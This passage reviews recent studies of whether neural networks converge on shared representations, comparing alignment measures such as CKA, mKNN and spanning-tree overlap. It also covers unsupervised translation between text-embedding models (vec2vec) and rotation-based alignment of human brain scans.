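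They also tried a version of CKA that gives most weight to inputs that are close together. This version showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods.

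The models' overall geometries may still be related even without the trend, because a calibrated score can stay above zero without growing with capability. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 still give some evidence for global convergence, though it is much weaker than before.

### Separating relations from distances

Gröger and colleagues' contrast between mKNN and CKA involves two differences at once. mKNN is local and considers only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate these differences by using four measures:

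| Scale | Which inputs are related | Whether their distances also agree |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mKNN | mKNN, weighted by agreement in distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant, and add a link whenever the two inputs are not yet connected, directly or through others. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the links in the two networks' trees, the overlap is

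$$S_{\mathrm{tree}}(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

This measure differs from mKNN in the earlier example, where six inputs form three tight pairs and two of the pairs swap positions in the second network. With one neighbour per input, mKNN was 1. Each tree has five links. The three links within pairs are the same in both networks, but the two between pairs differ, so the overlap is 0.6.

You et al. used the same 1,024 captioned images, 204 model pairs and calibration method. Spanning-tree overlap rose with model size much as mKNN did, and both were above chance for every pair. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. You et al. conclude that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

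But their global measure is more local than its name suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link between an input and its nearest neighbour. Every input has such a link, and at most two inputs can share one, so more than half the links in any tree join nearest neighbours. Two networks' trees could therefore overlap substantially without sharing any of the longer links. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long. Counting only the shared links between inputs that aren't close neighbours in either network would be a stricter test of global agreement.

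To bring in distances, they keep the same neighbours and links but give each shared one a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\big|\log \tilde D_X(i,j)-\log \tilde D_Y(i,j)\big|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tilde D$ is a distance divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that network, and $\tau$ is now a tolerance. With a large tolerance, every shared relation counts almost fully. With a small one, it counts only if the distances are nearly equal. The table shows the weight of a relation that is 10% longer in one network than in the other, and the share of the original alignment that remained on average:

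| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Local alignment remaining | Global alignment remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The increase with model size also flattened, at both scales and for both language and vision models, which is more informative. This flattening supports You and colleagues' view that the main contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. Results at the two scales diverged only at very strict tolerances. At 0.0001, local alignment was still significant for 89.7% of model pairs, but global alignment for only 40.2%.

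The percentages also give a rough idea of how much the distances of shared neighbours differ. All three local values are close to what we would expect if the differences in log distance followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, which corresponds to distances that differ by about 17%. That difference is not extreme, but it could still be a large discrepancy in layers where most distances are similar, as is common in high dimensions.

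The same pattern appeared when You and colleagues replaced Euclidean distances with ones adapted to the local shape of the data, and when they compared video models with language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) extends this approach by arranging many criteria for alignment according to how they relate to one another, rather than proposing one correct measure of convergence. It describes what two models share by the set of criteria they meet.

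### How fine the shared structure is

Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are about 1% of the collection, so a "local" neighbourhood can still be broad. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model holds when closer neighbours are available, by increasing the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million. mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours per input, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

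They explain the drop using the example of a picture of a car. In a small collection, both models might match it to the only other car. In a large one, the models might find different but reasonable matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* also points out that the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the input in a larger collection, so part of the decline is an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test becomes finer, but show that two language models, or two vision models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. The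 decline therefore indicates that the two modalities share a coarse arrangement but differ in its finer detail.

The effect of capability also depends on neighbourhood size. Koepke and colleagues found that, among a million candidates, stronger language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2 when the neighbourhood was ten items, but they did when it was 1% of the collection. This complicates the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Gröger and colleagues found convergence only in neighbourhoods of about that size.

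Koepke and colleagues also used the original 1,024 images to compare 55 language models with DINOv2. Many of these models were released after Huh and colleagues' study. When the researchers measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models' alignment levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by common-sense completion or text prediction. Anyone who claims that alignment grows with capability therefore has to specify how capability is measured.

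Better captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a Gemini model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Alignment rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its value between two vision models, while RSA was only 51% to 58% of its own. CKA depends mostly on a few strong directions, whereas RSA ranks all the distances. RSA was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions in each model, but 0.55 with all of them. The weaker directions were not noise, since models of the same modality agreed on them.

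Captions differ in quality as well as length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a caption as a noisy measurement of the scene. The noise lowers the alignment score by an amount that depends on how sensitive the language model is to a caption's incidental details. Correcting for this changed the ranking of models in two datasets and the interpretation of trends with size. A language model can therefore have a higher raw score either because it matches the image model better or because it is less sensitive to wording.

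### Translating embeddings without paired texts

If two representations have the same geometry, we might be able to align them without knowing which points correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. It proposes a "strong" Platonic hypothesis that models with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, share enough structure that we can learn to translate between them from unpaired examples. This is stronger than the original hypothesis because the shared structure must be recoverable, but it covers a narrower range of models.

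Their translator, vec2vec, maps each model's embeddings into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Its components are nonlinear networks. Jha and colleagues trained it on a million texts for each model, with no text in both sets, and imposed four conditions:

- Other networks, trained to detect translations, should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
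- Mapping an embedding into the common space and back should return the original.
- Translating an embedding to the other model and back should also return the original.
- The inner products among translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

To evaluate the result, they translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the target model belonged to the same text. The results depended on whether developers had built the two embedding models on the same type of pretrained network:

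| Pretrained networks | No translation | Matching by optimal transport | vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0% | 0% | 82% to 100% |
| Both BERT | 99% to 100% | 100% | 99% to 100% |

The first row tests the hypothesis, and its results are striking, especially since optimal transport received the complete set of target embeddings to match, while vec2vec had to generate its translations without them. The second row provides no evidence for the hypothesis because those models' embeddings were already compatible, perhaps through coordinates inherited from the same pretrained weights.

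Retrieval accuracy is a better measure of translation quality than cosine similarity. When Jha and colleagues translated GTR embeddings into E5's space, the translations from both vec2vec and optimal transport had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the correct embeddings. But vec2vec found the right text 84% of the time, while optimal transport almost never did. E5 embeddings probably have a large component in common, so even the wrong text's embedding can have a high cosine similarity with the correct one.

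A successful translation shows that both models place texts in clouds of points with similar and distinctive shapes. If the clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well, and no method could identify the correct one without paired examples. So the models must share irregularities specific enough to locate individual texts. Training never rewarded the translator for retrieving the right text, so this agreement can't simply be a product of the objective.

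But the result also depends on the translator's design and training. Its nonlinear networks can bend and stretch a space, so a successful translation doesn't show that the original embeddings differ only by a rotation. The condition on inner products assumes that the geometries are similar. When Jha and colleagues removed that condition, retrieval for one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%. Removing the condition on round trips or not tuning the training settings had the same effect. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several random starts. The results show that a good translation exists and can be found, but they don't show that the geometry alone determines it.

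The translations also worked less well on text unlike the questions and passages from Wikipedia that Jha and colleagues had trained them on. For models built on different networks, retrieval succeeded 53% to 100% of the time among 800 tweets, but only 1% to 60% of the time among 8,192 medical records. For translations to or from CLIP's text embeddings, the success rate ranged from 0% to 72%. The translated embeddings could still reveal private information. Using an existing method for reconstructing text from embeddings, the researchers recovered some content from up to 80% of the emails in a sample, depending on the pair of models.

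None of this requires the two models to have matching neurons or features, because the translator learns new coordinates for each model.

### Rotations between human brains

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used a stricter kind of translator on brain scans, allowing only rotations, which preserve all distances. The scans came from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs during functional MRI, most of them up to three times.

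For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to turn brain activity into an embedding that stays the same when the person sees the same photograph again. They then estimated a rotation between the embeddings of each pair of people, who had seen different photographs in the training data. To do this, they grouped each person's embeddings into clusters and matched the clusters by how similar they were to one another. They used these matches to estimate which embeddings correspond, fitted a rotation, and repeated these two steps to improve the fit.

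They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that played no part in training. A translated embedding from one person had to identify the matching photograph in the other person's embeddings:

| Embeddings and alignment | Correct photograph ranked first | Average rank | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the scans, no alignment | 0.7% | 189 | 0.39 |
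| Encoder, rotation fitted without pairs | 78% | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| Encoder, rotation fitted with pairs | 88% | 1.7 | 0.63 |

Chance would give an average rank of 258. Combining the pairwise rotations into one common space for all eight people raised the success rate without pairs from 78% to 82%.

The last two rows have the same RSA because a rotation leaves distances unchanged. The score therefore measures how similar the embeddings were before translation. The encoder did raise the score, which was only 0.39 for the simpler embeddings. It may have removed noise that hid a common geometry, or it may have made the embeddings more alike because all eight encoders had the same design and objective. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell which explanation is right. Using a different encoder design for each person would help distinguish them.

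An RSA of 0.63 is also well below the 1 that equal distances would give, even though retrieval was good. Retrieval succeeds if a photograph's translated embedding is closer to the right target than to 514 others, which can happen even when distances are considerably distorted. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues note that retrieval alone can't establish that the spaces differ only by a rotation.

They also mapped the embeddings of four artificial networks onto the brain embeddings, this time using paired images. With maps restricted to rotations, adjusted for the different numbers of dimensions, the best network identified the right photograph 29% of the time. With general linear maps, the best network reached 51%. The networks contain much of the information in the brain embeddings, but at different relative strengths. A study that reported only the linear result would miss that difference.
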